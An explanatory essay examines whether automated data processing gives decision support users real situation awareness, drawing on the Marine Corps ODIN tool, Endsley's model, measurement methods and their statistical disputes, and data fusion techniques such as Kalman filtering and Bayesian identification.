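# Whether automated data processing produces situation awareness in decision support systems

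## What situation awareness is and what is claimed for automated processing

Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of which things around them matter, what those things mean, and what will probably happen next. Research on it grew rapidly in the late 1980s, mostly with fighter pilots, and later spread to air traffic control, ships, nuclear power plants and hospitals. A decision support system is software that collects, combines or interprets data, or suggests actions, for a person who makes the decision. People who build and buy such systems often say that the software gives its users situation awareness.

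On 23 June 2026, for example, the U.S. Marine Corps (2026) announced that it would move its operational reporting to a tool called ODIN, the Operational Data Integration Nexus. ODIN runs inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for artificial intelligence and data. Under the old procedure, each unit wrote its situation report as prose, and each headquarters above it merged the reports by hand. Under the new one, according to Terrill (2026) in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, Marines enter structured data points, and the software combines them on a central dashboard covering areas such as personnel, equipment and supplies. The Corps said the change would take it from being "data-rich but information-poor" to "a state of information superiority".

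The U.S. Marine Corps did not use the words "situation awareness" in the announcement, but it promised at least as much. Commanders would get a single operational picture that updates continuously, a "collective consciousness across the force", and "decision superiority". The announcement treats these as one achievement, although the picture is on a screen, consciousness is in people's heads, and superior decisions are something people make. The Corps' order to its units, *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus*, describes the tool far more modestly, as an application that supports the reporting of situations.

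### Endsley's three levels

The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. She wrote it in 1988 and published a psychological model to go with it in 1995. Endsley and Jones (1997) restated both for the US Air Force in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*. Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. A person perceives "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean, and projects "their status in the near future".

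An invented example makes the levels easier to tell apart. An officer has the night watch on a cargo ship heading north at 12 knots. A tanker is six miles away on the starboard bow, and a trawler is moving slowly about three miles to starboard.

Perception for her means that she has noticed both vessels and knows their approximate bearings, distances and speeds. She has also seen from the trawler's lights that its nets are out.

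Comprehension means that she understands what these facts mean for her goal of getting her ship past safely. The tanker's bearing has stayed the same while its distance has shrunk, so the two ships are on a collision course. The tanker is on her starboard side, so under the collision rules she must keep clear. The trawler cannot manoeuvre freely.

Projection means she can predict how the scene will develop. If nobody changes course, the ships will meet in about twenty minutes. The natural move is to turn to starboard and pass behind the tanker, but the trawler is moving into the water she would turn into, so a turn that is easy now will be awkward in ten minutes.

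A person can reach one level of situation awareness without reaching the next. A cadet standing beside her might read every bearing correctly and not see that there was a problem. Endsley and Jones say that novices in general may match experienced people at perception but fall far short of them at comprehension. They attribute this to limits on attention and working memory, which experienced people get around by storing patterns. The officer has seen a steady bearing before, so she does not have to work out the geometry from scratch.

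In this definition, "relevant" means relevant to somebody's goals. The trawler's skipper is looking at the same water but needs to know different things, so no list of facts about a scene, however complete, counts as situation awareness for everyone in it.

Awareness in this sense also doesn't include the decision, so the officer can understand everything and still choose badly. Endsley and Jones nevertheless call awareness the major factor behind the quality of decisions. They argue that experienced people under time pressure seldom compare options, and instead know how to respond as soon as they recognise what kind of situation they are in. If that is right, a mistake about the situation leads almost directly to a mistaken action.

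The U.S. Marine Corps' *Information Knowledge Management* (2026), a manual dated eight days after the ODIN announcement, defines situational awareness much as Endsley does. It is "knowledge and understanding of the current situation", including the ability to anticipate the effects of future actions. The manual divides it into information, which staff and subordinate units supply, and skill, which comes from the commander's experience, judgement and intuition. By this account, a dashboard can add to the information but does not change the commander's skill.

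### What the machine takes over

Decision support systems differ a good deal in how much they do. The usual way of sorting them comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. On the officer's bridge they look like this:

- Acquiring information: the radar sweeps the area, and a receiver picks up the positions that other ships broadcast.
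- Analysing information: software joins successive positions into tracks, computes how close each vessel will come and when, and marks the tanker as a danger.
- Selecting an action: the software recommends a turn of 40 degrees to starboard.
- Carrying out the action: the autopilot makes the turn.

The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. At the analysis stage, it might only draw the tracks, or it might also rank the vessels by danger and hide the harmless ones. When selecting an action, it might offer several options, offer one, or choose one and carry it out unless the officer objects.

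Researchers often use the degree of automation as a single scale for comparing whole systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, presents it as the trade-off model that grew out of the stages and the levels within them. A system's degree of automation rises as it covers later stages and covers them more fully. A bridge system that recommends a turn therefore ranks above one that only displays tracks, and one that also steers ranks above both. It is less clear how to rank a system with very thorough analysis and no recommendations against one with crude analysis and a single recommended course. Comparisons are clearest when one system does everything the other does and more.

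When a machine takes over part of a task, the work left to the operator, the person who uses the system and answers for the outcome, also changes. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Before the software, the officer plotted the tanker herself, and that was how she learned that its bearing was steady. Now she watches a screen that shows the answer. She may be better informed as a result, or she may have lost the activity that kept her informed.

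The analysis stage and Endsley's upper levels have such similar names that they are easy to confuse. The software "projects" that the tanker will pass within two hundred metres, and projection is also the highest level of awareness. But the software's projection is a number in a computer, and it can be correct while the officer is looking at the trawler. Endsley's definition concerns what a person knows, so computation can satisfy it only by changing what someone knows, and whether it does is a question about people.

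### From data to understanding

The phrase "data-rich but information-poor" draws on an old model from information science, a ladder or pyramid that rises from data to information, knowledge and usually wisdom. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (*MCDP 6*, 1996), which the Corps still lists as current doctrine, presents a military version with four levels and names the activity that leads from each to the next. Processing turns raw data into processed data, as when software plots radar echoes as tracks on a chart. Cognition turns processed data into knowledge, such as the fact that a tanker is on a collision course. Judgement turns knowledge into understanding, a complete mental image of the situation that explains why things are happening and lets the commander anticipate what comes next. The doctrine equates understanding with situational awareness.

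Endsley and Jones used a similar hierarchy and placed situation awareness at its top two levels, knowledge and understanding. They described data as whatever is out there, information as the part of it that a person wants to know, and awareness as starting with what the person actually knows.

More data at the bottom of the ladder need not produce more awareness at the top, partly because human attention is limited. Endsley and Jones note that in the 1991 Gulf War the coalition's command centre had the equipment to handle more than 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day. No staff can absorb that many. Attending to one thing also takes attention from others. In a review of airliner accidents that involved pilot error, Endsley attributed 31 per cent to poor awareness caused by attention problems in acquiring data. Automated processing can help because it replaces hundreds of echoes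 with one track, and a person can hold a few tracks in mind. The same argument appears in the 1996 doctrine, where moving information up the ladder gives the commander fewer pieces to consider at once.

The other part of the answer is logical, and reducing the number of pieces does not address it. Frické argued in *The knowledge pyramid* (2009) that the whole hierarchy is unsound. He found a central logical error in it and traced its philosophical background to operationalism and inductivism, two outdated positions. Operationalism holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, and inductivism holds that general knowledge builds up from accumulated observations. *Models metaphors and symbols for information and knowledge systems* (2014) records many critics of the assumption that a system that processes enough data will produce information and then knowledge.

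The system on a ship's bridge records single facts, such as a vessel's position at a certain time. The statement "Trawlers here turn back when they reach the edge of the bank" goes beyond any number of such facts because it also applies to what trawlers will do tonight. "The trawler is turning because its nets are full" gives a reason, which is not part of a position record. To get from the records to either statement, somebody has to add an assumption that the records do not contain.

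The objection is a good one, but it proves less than some of its supporters would like, because software adds assumptions too. A program that predicts the tanker's position in twenty minutes assumes that the tanker will hold its course and speed, which is usually a good assumption. The objection therefore doesn't rule out machine output at the higher levels of situation awareness, but it does show that such output depends on what the designers, or training on other cases, added to tonight's data. If the trawler's crew have not set their transmitter to show that they are fishing, the software may treat the trawler as free to move, and more frequent position reports will not correct the mistake.

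The 1996 doctrine went further and called judgement a purely human skill, beyond any artificial intelligence of the time. That remark about machines is thirty years old and cannot settle much about the software of 2026. The 2026 manual draws roughly the same line between people and machines, but does not rely on the limits of current technology. It holds that data and information can exist and move without people, while knowledge and understanding require a person to take part. This is more a definition than a discovery, but it is the Corps' own, and it fits only part of the Corps' claim for ODIN. A dashboard may well fix a shortage of information in this sense, but a collective consciousness belongs with knowledge and understanding, so a person has to do some of the work.

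Sharing data also does not guarantee that people will understand it the same way. Endsley and Jones expected that crews with different goals, experience and languages would understand the same data very differently, and that they would not always notice the differences.

### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that automated processing produces situation awareness may mean any of the following:

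- The software arrives at a correct description of the situation.
- The people who use the software understand the situation better than they would without it.
- Those people make better decisions.

The claim about the machine's description is the easiest to test. An evaluator can do it without a human operator, by comparing the output with an independent record of what was really there. The comparison shows whether each vessel was where the screen put it, whether the software identified it correctly, and whether the forecasts came true. The record has to include objects the sensors missed, because scoring a system only on the objects it detected makes it look better than it is.

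Testing the claim about understanding requires comparing what operators know at a given moment with the truth, both when they use the system and when they work without it. Showing that the screen is accurate is not enough. Established methods can score what operators know, but they have their own problems. Asking officers whether they feel well informed is not enough either, because a person with a clear but mistaken picture also feels well informed. The 1996 doctrine similarly warns that impressively displayed information "appears especially reliable", while a commander who gets it second-hand loses the sense of how uncertain it is.

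Showing that a system improves decisions requires comparing choices or outcomes by a standard other than the system's own recommendation. Terrill quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, as reporting that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Timing the decisions is enough to check the claim about speed, but checking the claim about rigor and judgment requires someone to determine, without consulting Maven, what a good targeting decision would have been.

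Evidence for one version is not evidence for the others. The description on the bridge screen may be perfect while the officer attends to something else. She may understand the scene better than the screen shows it because she has looked out of the window and seen the trawler's lights. She may understand it completely and still turn the wrong way. Her decisions may also improve while her understanding gets worse, because an officer who follows the recommended courses without looking will usually keep clear of other ships if those courses are usually good. In a trial that counted only near misses on ordinary nights, this would look like a success. Testing her understanding would also require nights on which the recommendation was wrong.

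## How situation awareness is measured and whether it predicts performance

Testing whether a display helps the officer understand the scene around her ship requires measuring what she knows. Mantua (2023) notes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that maintaining or improving situation awareness is a common requirement for systems under test. But testers have no single standard method for measuring it, so they treat it differently from one programme to the next, and sometimes poorly.

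*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi, 2026) combines 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies, and counts 38 measurement tools. Some tools test people with factual questions about the situation. Others use people's ratings of their own awareness, ratings by trained observers, or sensor recordings of the eyes and body. For most of the 38 tools, there is little evidence that they measure what they should.

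### Stopping the simulation

The best-supported tool for measuring situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The officer stands her watch in a simulator, which freezes and blanks every display at a moment she cannot predict. She answers questions about the situation at that moment, the evaluator compares her answers with the simulator's record, and the watch resumes.

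Suppose the freeze comes four minutes into the encounter with the tanker and the trawler. These questions and answers are invented:

| Level | Question | Truth | Her answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | How far away is the tanker? | 4.8 miles | About 5 miles | 1 |
| Perception | On which side is the trawler? | Starboard | Starboard | 1 |
| Comprehension | Which ship must keep clear, yours or the tanker? | Mine | Mine | 1 |
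| Comprehension | Can the trawler manoeuvre freely? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Projection | If nobody turns, when will you meet the tanker? | In 16 minutes | In 15 minutes | 1 |
| Projection | Will a turn to starboard be as easy in ten minutes as it is now? | No | Yes | 0 |

She gets two out of two for perception, one out of two for comprehension and one out of two for projection. Her total of four out of six doesn't show that both mistakes concern the trawler, which is why Moens and colleagues advise against adding scores across levels. They also recommend 10 to 15 questions at each freeze and at least two or three freezes per scenario, at random times. The number of questions matters because a person who knows nothing will still get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

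The officer in the example may have overlooked the trawler's lights, which is a failure of perception, or seen them and forgotten what they mean, which is a failure of comprehension. The test can't show which happened because it had no question about the lights. Scoring a SAGAT answer is objective, but choosing the questions takes expert judgement about what the officer needs to know.

The blank screens cause a different problem. An officer may not remember the tanker's distance because she knows exactly where to read it. This lowers her SAGAT score, although on a working bridge she might need only half a second to check.

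The questions may also change the awareness they are meant to measure. Someone who has just answered two questions about a trawler is likely to look at it when the screens come back. Endsley found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that checked for it. That is reassuring about the interruption, but it doesn't settle whether people know more after a freeze than they otherwise would, and Moens and colleagues regard that question as open. The method is also limited to simulations, because a real ship can't be frozen.

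### Asking while the task runs

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on during questioning. The officer is told that a question is waiting, accepts it when she is ready, and answers it while she keeps working. The tester records whether she is right and how long she takes. An officer who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should reply quickly, so she can score well on SPAM without memorizing information that is on the screen.

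The drawback of SPAM is that her response time depends on more than her awareness. A slow answer may mean that she didn't know, or that she was busy with the helm. Because she can put off a question until things calm down, SPAM also tends to sample calmer moments, when awareness is least in doubt.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), Endsley pooled 243 studies to compare SAGAT and SPAM. She found that SPAM interfered with the work in 6 of the 15 studies that examined this (40 per cent). She also compared sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices or between two displays. Sensitivity was 94 per cent for SAGAT, 64 per cent for SPAM and 73 per cent for other questions asked during the task.

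The 94 per cent figure comes only from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, with freezes during the scenario, separate scores for each level or question, and enough participants. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5 per cent, which is still well above SPAM's. A tester who does not meet these conditions should expect the lower figure or worse.

This definition of sensitivity also assumes that the theory is correct. If researchers expected a new display to help but it did not, and SAGAT correctly showed no difference, the study would count against SAGAT. A measure that showed differences too readily would be rated as sensitive.

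### Feeling aware and being aware

Asking people how aware they were is much easier. In the most popular version, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the officer rates herself on a set of numerical scales after her watch. This costs almost nothing, doesn't interrupt her work and can be done on a real ship.

An officer rating her own situation awareness can't lower her score for a trawler she doesn't know she has misunderstood. A more experienced officer who had noticed the trawler's lights and was worrying about the turn might rate herself lower.

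Most studies that compared SART with factual questions found no significant correlation, though a few found a moderate one. Moens and colleagues report Endsley's explanation that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload. In a study of another tool, which scores both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them, people with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. This is only one study, but its result fits Endsley's explanation and would not be expected if SART measured knowledge of the situation. The outcome can also affect the ratings, since someone whose watch ended well may decide afterwards that she knew what was going on.

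Confidence is worth measuring in its own right, because an officer who has lost track will look again only if she realises it. The useful measure is how closely her confidence matches how often she is right, which requires factual questions as well as ratings.

Researchers still use self-ratings to measure situation awareness. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) models operators in nuclear control rooms, using simulator trials and 212 reports of plant events. Its neural network predicts an operator's SART score from factors such as training and stress, with an average error of 13.8 per cent. Because SART is a self-rating, even a network with no error would predict only how aware operators say they feel, though the abstract describes the result as real-time cognitive monitoring.

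Ratings by observers don't depend on officers knowing what they have missed, but observers can't see awareness. In hospitals, observers commonly score teams on several skills at once, and they tend to agree less about situation awareness than about skills such as communication.

### Reading eyes and bodies

Sensors could measure situation awareness continuously without interrupting the officer with questions, which would suit a real ship's bridge. Eye tracking is the most common method. A camera can show that the officer looked at the trawler for two seconds, and if she never looked at it or its radar symbol, she probably doesn't know much about it. But she can look at the trawler without noticing it, let alone understanding what it is doing, so eye tracking mainly provides evidence about perception, the first of Endsley's levels.

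In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed how well physiological signals match direct measures of situation awareness. Measures of where people looked and for how long tended to agree with the direct measures, while blink rate and pupil size did not. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, only four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure, even though each study could test several.

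*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) reports a more demanding experiment, which used six kinds of sensor to monitor each person's heart, skin, breathing, eyes, electrical brain activity and brain blood oxygen. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) The 31 participants, most of whom had never flown an aircraft, spent 24 minutes on a NASA simulation in which they watched dials, tracked a target, answered radio calls and balanced fuel. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. A perception question might be whether a certain pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on several pumps at once, and a projection question might be whether the tank would run too low within 30 seconds.

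The researchers then tried to predict the scores from the sensors, and tested the predictions on data they had not used to build the models. On their scale, 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average score every time. The models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Because models built on shuffled scores did worse still, Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry some information about every level. They may be right, but a system could not use a comprehension estimate that scored 0.00 to detect that the officer had misread the trawler.

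SAGAT is the best available measure for use in a simulator, and Moens and colleagues recommend it as current best practice. They add that the support for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Some researchers think awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment, but Moens and colleagues found few tools for measuring it at that level.

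### The correlation with performance

Awareness scores matter to a buyer mainly if people who score well also perform well. Bakdash and colleagues (2021), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, made the largest attempt to test this. They collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation (*r*) was 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect positive one.

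Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other. The correlation here is 0.26 and its square is about 0.07, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. If both scores follow bell curves, an officer who scores in the top half for awareness has about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 per cent if there were no association.

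Correlations also vary widely around the average. Bakdash and colleagues put the plausible range for individual correlations at −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness scores could predict performance well in some cases and be weakly associated with worse performance in others. They conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and suggest that the major theories may need revision.

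One possible reason for the low correlation is random error in the tests, which pulls correlations towards zero. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means a test has no random error. If the awareness test and the performance test each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.52 would be observed as 0.26. A reliability of 0.5 is plausible, since estimates for SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 in one study of nursing students. But researchers have published too little about the reliability of these tests to show how much of the shortfall comes from random error.

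Another reason is that performance depends on more than awareness. In sports, SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance scores, and a review of that research suggested that physical ability was the reason.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics* of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, reports a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The difference between this result and the less encouraging one from Bakdash and colleagues may be mostly in wording. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of about 0.3 medium, so 0.26 is also close to moderate, and Bakdash and colleagues describe their averages as approximately medium or lower. Only some of the 265 effects in the 2026 meta-analysis concern performance, because they also include associations between awareness and seven factors that may influence it,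 such as the type of task.

Even a strong correlation would not show that raising awareness raises performance. Experienced officers probably know more about the scene and also handle ships better, but giving a novice the same knowledge would not give her the same skill. A buyer wants to know how changing the display affects the same person's performance, which a correlation across different people does not show.

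### The dispute over which results to count

Endsley's review gave a much higher figure. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, restate its results as an average correlation of 0.46 between awareness and performance, with awareness predicting performance in 89 per cent of studies that used objective measures. That correlation would account for 21 per cent of the variation in performance, three times as much as the lower figure.

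Much of the gap comes from which results Endsley averaged. Her review appeared online in 2019, before its print date, and Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticized its method in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. Endsley gave a paper the top score for predictiveness if at least one correlation in it was positive and statistically significant, that is, unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real association. A paper with one significant result out of ten therefore scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. She also left nonsignificant results out of the average correlation, except for some that were close to significance.

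Scoring papers this way makes a high mark likely. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and the tests are independent. A single test on 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of being significant, and the chance that at least one of three is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent. With ten tests it is over 99 per cent. Even if awareness had nothing to do with performance, ten tests would produce at least one significant result about 40 per cent of the time.

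The average has a similar problem. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant by the test in question, or about 0.27 to count as nearly significant, and the average leaves out anything smaller. If the true correlation were 0.20, the average from studies of this size could never be that low, however many studies there were.

Bakdash and colleagues re-examined the papers in Endsley's list and found 38 they could use, with 241 correlations. More than half of these (124) were not significant. Including all of them lowered the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.29, and about 92 per cent of the individual correlations were below 0.46. Even 0.29 may be too high, since 14 of the papers mentioned or implied another 139 results but left out the numbers because the results were not significant.

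Endsley justified her choice by pointing out, correctly, that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures." How well the officer knows her fuel level should not predict how far she stays from the tanker, and averaging in that correlation would make awareness look less useful than it is. But researchers should decide which pairs belong together before looking at the results, because treating a pair as relevant when it turns out to be significant assumes the relationship being tested.

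In their 2025 reply to a wider attack on their profession, Endsley and Sasangohar object that the work by Bakdash and colleagues does not account for how different aspects of awareness relate to different aspects of performance. They repeat the 0.46 figure and do not answer the complaint about filtering. The critics are right about the statistics, and 0.26 to 0.29 is the better estimate of the average published correlation. Endsley may still be right that well-matched aspects of awareness and performance would correlate more strongly, and the wide range in the larger meta-analysis allows for this. Testing it would require choosing the pairs before calculating the correlations.

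Bakdash and colleagues say that Endsley also used the at-least-one rule to score SAGAT's sensitivity, so the 94 per cent figure is probably too high, though they did not recalculate it.

### Whether awareness is only a name for doing well

An older objection is that situation awareness explains nothing, however well anyone measures it. Suppose the officer turns to starboard and hits the trawler. An investigator who says she hit it because she had lost situation awareness may have no evidence of that loss except the collision. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned against this kind of circular reasoning, in which awareness becomes the cause of itself. He accepted the term as a description of something that needs explaining, but as a cause he called it "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would get in the way of research.

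In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended this criticism to other concepts, mainly complacency, the supposed tendency of people to stop checking automation that usually works. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on what people observably do.

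Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had devised the four stages of automation, answered in 2008. They pointed to a large body of experiments on awareness, workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, backed by computer models. They also argued that these concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can refute claims about them.

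In SAGAT, when the simulation freezes and the officer says that the trawler can manoeuvre freely, the evaluator marks this wrong before anyone knows whether she will hit it. She could still hit the trawler after giving six right answers, or miss it by luck after giving six wrong ones. Because the outcome doesn't determine the score, the score can help to explain the outcome without circularity.

The weak correlations are awkward for Endsley's theory, but they help answer the objection that it is circular. If situation awareness were just another word for good performance, the two should correlate almost perfectly, yet the average correlation is only 0.26. Critics can fairly say that researchers who count only the significant results make the theory circular again, because then no finding could count against it.

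The objection applies fully when nobody measured awareness at the time, as in most accidents. According to *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), loss of awareness has become the favoured explanation for mishaps in aviation and elsewhere. An investigator who blames a collision on it usually has no answers from a freeze to rely on. Voice recordings or logs may show what the officer believed about the trawler a few minutes earlier. Without such evidence, saying that she lost situation awareness only restates that she hit the trawler and suggests that it was her fault.

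## How software turns data into a description of a situation

Whether a machine describes a situation correctly depends on what its software does with the data. Software that draws on several sources has to combine their reports into one estimate of which objects are present, how they relate to each other and what they will probably do. This process is called data fusion.

The best-known account of data fusion is the JDL model, devised in the late 1980s by the data fusion group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US Defense Department research committee. Steinberg, Bowman and White revised it in 1999. The table applies the revised model's four main levels to the officer's situation on the bridge, now that a second trawler has joined the first.

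| Level | What goes in | What comes out | On the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Signals | Raw sensor signals | Detections | An echo to starboard stands out from the waves |
| 1. Objects | Detections and reports | Objects with a position, course and identity | The echo is a trawler moving at 3 knots |
| 2. Situation | Objects and what is known of them | Relations between objects | The two trawlers are towing one net between them |
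| 3. Impact | Objects, relations and possible actions | Consequences for somebody's goals | A turn to starboard would take the ship into the net |

Level 4 covers the system's assessment of itself, such as whether its radar has drifted out of alignment.

The levels sort problems by what software has to estimate, but the software need not work through them in order. It can forecast a collision from two ships' tracks without working out anything else about the ships, and a machine learning system may infer a situation directly from raw measurements. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who helped develop the model and say of its origin "We made it up," warn in *Evolution of the JDL Model* against reading the level numbers as a fixed sequence.

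People also use the level numbers inconsistently. Passmore's *Reclassifying Fusion* counts at least ten naming schemes in current use. In some of them, "Level 2 fusion" means only combining features of signals, so a buyer should ask what a vendor means by the phrase.

### From echoes to tracks

A radar picks up echoes from waves and rain as well as ships. At Level 0, the software has to separate them, usually by keeping only echoes above a certain strength. Suppose it checks 100,000 patches of sea on each sweep, and an empty patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an echo above the threshold. Each sweep will then show about ten vessels that don't exist. Raising the threshold removes most of them, but it also removes small wooden boats, which reflect little. If no other sensor picks up such a boat, the later levels can't recover it.

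At Level 1, the software has to match new detections to the vessels it is already tracking. It predicts where each vessel should be by now, searches for a detection near that point, and uses the detection to correct its estimate. A standard tool for the correction is the Kalman filter, which in its simplest form is:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* is the weight on the new measurement. It equals the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction, divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the software predicts that the tanker is 5.0 miles away, with a typical error of 0.1 miles, and the radar measures 4.5 miles, with a typical error of 0.2 miles. Then *K* is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 4.9 miles. Staying this close to the prediction is appropriate if the radar was off, but not if the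 tanker has just sped up.

A filter that assumes steady motion lags behind a vessel that manoeuvres, while the estimates of one that follows every measurement closely jump about. *IMM Estimator in Multisensor Multitarget Tracking for Air Traffic Control and Autonomous Driving* (Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom, 2023) describes a method that runs several filters side by side to address both problems. For aircraft, one filter assumes steady flight and the others assume a change of speed, a right turn or a left turn. The software keeps updating the probability of each and blends their estimates. An exact solution would have to follow every possible sequence of the four kinds of motion, which is more than a million sequences (4¹⁰) after ten steps, whereas the blended method needs only four filters.

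The method works well enough to be used where lives depend on it. ARTAS, a tracking system based on it, went into service in the mid-1990s, and by 2023 air traffic control centres in 43 member states of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, were using it. This strongly supports the claim that processing gives the machine a correct description of positions and courses.

The remaining errors often come from matching a report to the wrong object. Blom and colleagues note that a false measurement can look like the start of a manoeuvre, and that reports often arrive with no identity or the wrong one. Tracks of neighbouring aircraft could also merge, and the developers of ARTAS changed its matching method to prevent this. On the officer's screen, the two trawlers might swap labels after passing close together. Every position would still be correct, but the screen would show the wrong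 trawler as fishing.

### Identification and double-counted evidence

Software usually identifies objects by combining pieces of evidence, none of which is conclusive. Suppose 1 per cent of the vessels that a naval patrol ship's sensors detect are hostile. One sensor reports "hostile" for 90 per cent of the hostile vessels and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, so a hostile vessel is nine times as likely as a harmless one to be reported as hostile.

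Bayes' rule gives the probability that a contact is hostile after such a report. The rule multiplies the odds before the report by the ratio of nine. A probability of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99, so the new odds are:

1/99 × 9 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. Counting contacts gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and 90 of those trigger a report, while 9,900 are harmless and 990 of those also trigger one. So 90 of the 1,080 reports are correct.

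If a second report arrives with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the software can multiply the odds by nine again. The odds become 9 to 11, a probability of 45 per cent. A third such report would raise the probability to 88 per cent.

But suppose a helicopter crew sent the original report to two headquarters and both forwarded it to the ship, so the software receives two messages from different senders. Once the crew had made the report, the second message was equally likely to arrive whether the contact was hostile or harmless. Its ratio is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 8 per cent. Software that multiplies by nine again will show 45 per cent, and checking its arithmetic will not reveal the error.

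Sources can also be only partly independent. Two sensors might use the same library of radar signatures and so misidentify some of the same harmless vessels as hostile. If the second sensor reports as hostile half of the harmless contacts that the first misidentified, and 90 per cent of the hostile ones that the first detected, its ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. The probability that the contact is hostile then rises to only about 14 per cent.

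Software needs a record of where each report came from, called its pedigree. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004), in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, treat such records as essential to successful fusion. They also point out that most common methods of combining sources assume the sources are equally reliable, which is often false. When nobody can test a source against known objects, Steinberg (2006), in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, proposes judging its reliability from all the available information together. That is sensible, but copied reports can mislead this method, because two copies always agree and so make each other look reliable.

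The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, the first report raises the probability to just 0.9 per cent. The sensor can't supply the starting figure, so it has to come from earlier experience of these waters and may be out of date.

### Relations and threats

Knowing the position and type of every vessel isn't enough to establish how the vessels relate to one another. Steinberg gives the example that knowing a person is healthy, wealthy and wise doesn't tell us whom that person is married to. He points out that most relations of interest in a situation can't be observed directly, so the software has to infer them from the characteristics and behavior of the related things.

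The officer's software might contain a rule that two trawlers on parallel courses, at the same low speed and a few hundred metres apart, are towing one net. The software then adds a net to its description that no sensor has detected. This is useful if the net exists, because she must not steer between the boats. But two trawlers slowly heading home together also fit the rule. Similarly, in Steinberg's military examples, software that has found a fire-control radar can infer that missile launchers are near it, and software that has found two parties communicating can infer that they are cooperating. The second inference is risky, since two ships may be talking on the radio only to keep out of each other's way.

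Threat assessment, at Level 3, adds intentions. Steinberg adopts a common analysis that treats a threat as a combination of capability, opportunity and intent. If a fast boat heads for a warship, its type gives some idea of its capability, and its distance gives some idea of its opportunity. The software has to infer its intent from a model of how attackers behave, but a fisherman racing to protect his nets may produce the same track.

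The outcome also depends on how the two crews respond to each other. If the officer turns, the tanker's crew may turn too, so a forecast that assumes other ships will hold their course can be wrong even when all its measurements are correct.

Llinas and colleagues thought fusion systems were least prepared for opponents who change their methods. Military laboratories had built the systems' templates, the patterns they search for, by studying the equipment and signals of conventional armies. Terrorist groups were much less predictable in their tactics and targets, and Llinas and colleagues concluded that such systems would not give planners what they needed. They proposed that analysts search past data for new patterns, generalise them into a model, test it on further cases and only then use it in the fusion system. This should help, but the system still can't recognise a method of attack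 until a similar pattern has appeared somewhere.

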